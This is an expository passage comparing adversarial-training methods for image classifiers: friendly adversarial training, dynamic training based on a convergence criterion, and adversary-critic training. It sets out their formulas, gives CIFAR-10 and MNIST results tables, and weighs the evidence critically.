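Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that full-length PGD can push an image too far into the region where clean images of another class lie, so the network has to give different labels to inputs it represents similarly. In their two-class test, the network's internal features for the two classes mixed heavily under full-length PGD, but much less when PGD stopped at the first wrong label.

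Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the input with the lowest loss among those that the model misclassifies by at least a set amount ρ:

loss for the correct class − lowest loss for any class ≥ ρ

With cross-entropy, the left side equals the highest logit minus the correct class's logit, so ρ is a required logit margin, like κ. In practice, the attack takes τ more steps after the label changes and then stops, without measuring this margin. If the label never changes, it takes all its steps.

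Zhang and colleagues describe τ times the step size as an approximation of ρ, but this product is a distance in pixel values, so the resulting margin depends on the slope. In the linear example with steps of 0.03, the first successful input has a margin of 0.40. Each further step adds 0.48, so τ = 2 gives a margin of 1.36.

As τ grew, accuracy on clean images fell steadily. Accuracy under attack rose at first but levelled off at a τ of about 2, so Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3. Stopping early also reduces the computation needed for training. This reduction shrinks as training goes on, because the network gets harder to fool and the attack needs more steps to change a label. The attacks therefore get stronger without a preset schedule.

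Friendly training also allows larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 largely failed with budgets above 0.06 per pixel, while friendly training kept working.

### Measuring how far the search has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, stop the attack according to how much more it could raise the loss. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition, is

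c(x′) = ε‖∇f(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇f(x′)

where f is the loss for the correct label and ε is the limit per pixel. If the loss were linear, c would be exactly the increase still available within the budget. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel has already moved by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A low value of c doesn't guarantee that the attack has changed the label. In the linear example with ε = 0.25 and cross-entropy loss, c is 0.48 at the clean image, 1.00 at the boundary and 0 when every pixel has reached the limit. The value is low at the clean image because the model is fairly confident there and the gradient is small. In the 20 examples that Wang and colleagues plotted from an adversarially trained network, c fell consistently as the attack continued.

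They found that strong attacks early in training can do harm. Replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data made the final network more robust. Their dynamic training therefore stops the attack on each image once c falls to a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and drops steadily to zero by pass 100, after which nearly every attack runs its full ten steps. They also prove that training converges to within an error proportional to the remaining c. The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak within each image's budget, which may not be true of real networks.

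The table compares the methods on a large CIFAR-10 network with a test budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues took the first two rows from Wang and colleagues and evaluated their own networks in the same way.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 20 steps | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Dynamic | 85.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
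| Friendly, budget 8/255 | 89.3% | 65.5% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, budget 16/255 | 87.0% | 65.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

With the usual budget, friendly training raised clean accuracy by two points and barely changed accuracy under the two stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that robustness needn't reduce accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues report 95.2 per cent clean accuracy for a network of this type without adversarial training, about six points more than the best figure in the table.

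The gains in robustness also depend on the attack used to measure them. Dynamic training gained 2.9 points under PGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.5 under the margin loss. Friendly training with the larger budget gained 4.1 points under cross-entropy and 1.9 under the margin loss. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the two friendly networks' accuracy by less than a point, but this doesn't test them against a different attack. On the six networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked with an L∞ budget and all their losses, cross-entropy gave robust accuracies 2.8 to 6.2 points higher than the targeted attack. Differences of two or three points between training methods could therefore shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

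Dynamic training and friendly training both start with weaker attacks, and the experiment with the fast gradient sign method suggests that this alone accounts for some of the benefit. They differ at the end of training, when dynamic training uses attacks that go as far as they can, while friendly training still stops each attack soon after the label changes. A comparison that varied only the final stage would help settle which ending is better.

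### Matching the confidence of clean images

In contrast to friendly training, Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, favor attacks that push inputs well past the decision boundary. They argue that a robust classifier's adversarial examples should look like real members of the target class, so that a person would make the same mistake. An input close to the boundary tends to keep features of its original class and so fail this test.

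Their attack uses a confidence cutoff C equal to the network's average confidence on clean images of the target class. During training, it aims for the class with the nearest boundary and takes steps of length

(log C − log p_t) / ‖∇ log p_t‖₂

until the target's probability reaches C, or for at most five steps. A second network, the critic, learns to tell these inputs from real images of the target class. The classifier learns to label clean images correctly and also to make its adversarial examples fool the critic. To do this, it needs gradients through the attack itself, which makes training more expensive.

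Tying the cutoff to the model's confidence on the clean image avoids the problem of logit scale. In a two-class linear model, an attack that stops when it matches that confidence ends as far past the decision boundary as the clean image lies before it, whatever the temperature. In the linear example, this attack would stop at a margin of 2, after moving the input by a distance of 1.0.

Matyasko and Chau tested the idea only on handwritten digits. The table gives their results for a fully connected network, with the average perturbation shown as a share of the image's norm. The last column is for their own attack, with the cutoff set to the network's confidence on the original image.

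| Training | Error on clean digits | To the boundary (DeepFool) | To the boundary (Carlini and Wagner) | To clean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.46% | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.173 |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 0.90% | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.299 |
| Margin maximisation | 0.84% | 0.262 | 0.230 | 0.453 |
| Adversary critic | 1.18% | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.575 |

The critic's measured benefit depends on where the attack stops. Training with the critic, rather than ordinary training, made the perturbation needed to reach the boundary 2.2 times as long, as measured by DeepFool, and the one needed to reach clean confidence 3.3 times as long. In the ordinary network, reaching clean confidence took a perturbation only 1.3 times as long as reaching the boundary, so the margin must have risen much faster after the crossing than before it. With the critic, reaching clean confidence took a perturbation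 twice as long as reaching the boundary, as in the linear model.

The critic's network was the most robust of the four by every measure, although it made more errors on clean digits than the other two robust networks. However, the adversarial training in this comparison used a one-step attack, which is weaker than the PGD training described above.

Matyasko and Chau also asked people to label the high-confidence adversarial digits. People chose the attacker's target for 88 per cent of the digits made against the critic's network, 19 per cent of those made against the adversarially trained network, and 0.6 per cent of those made against the ordinary one. Larger perturbations must explain part of this difference, since the attack had to change the digits over three times as much to fool the critic's network as to fool the ordinary one. The labels also complicate the scoring of these attacks,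 because if most people read an altered 1 as a 7, a model that classifies it as a 7 hasn't clearly made a mistake, yet the usual robustness score counts it as one.
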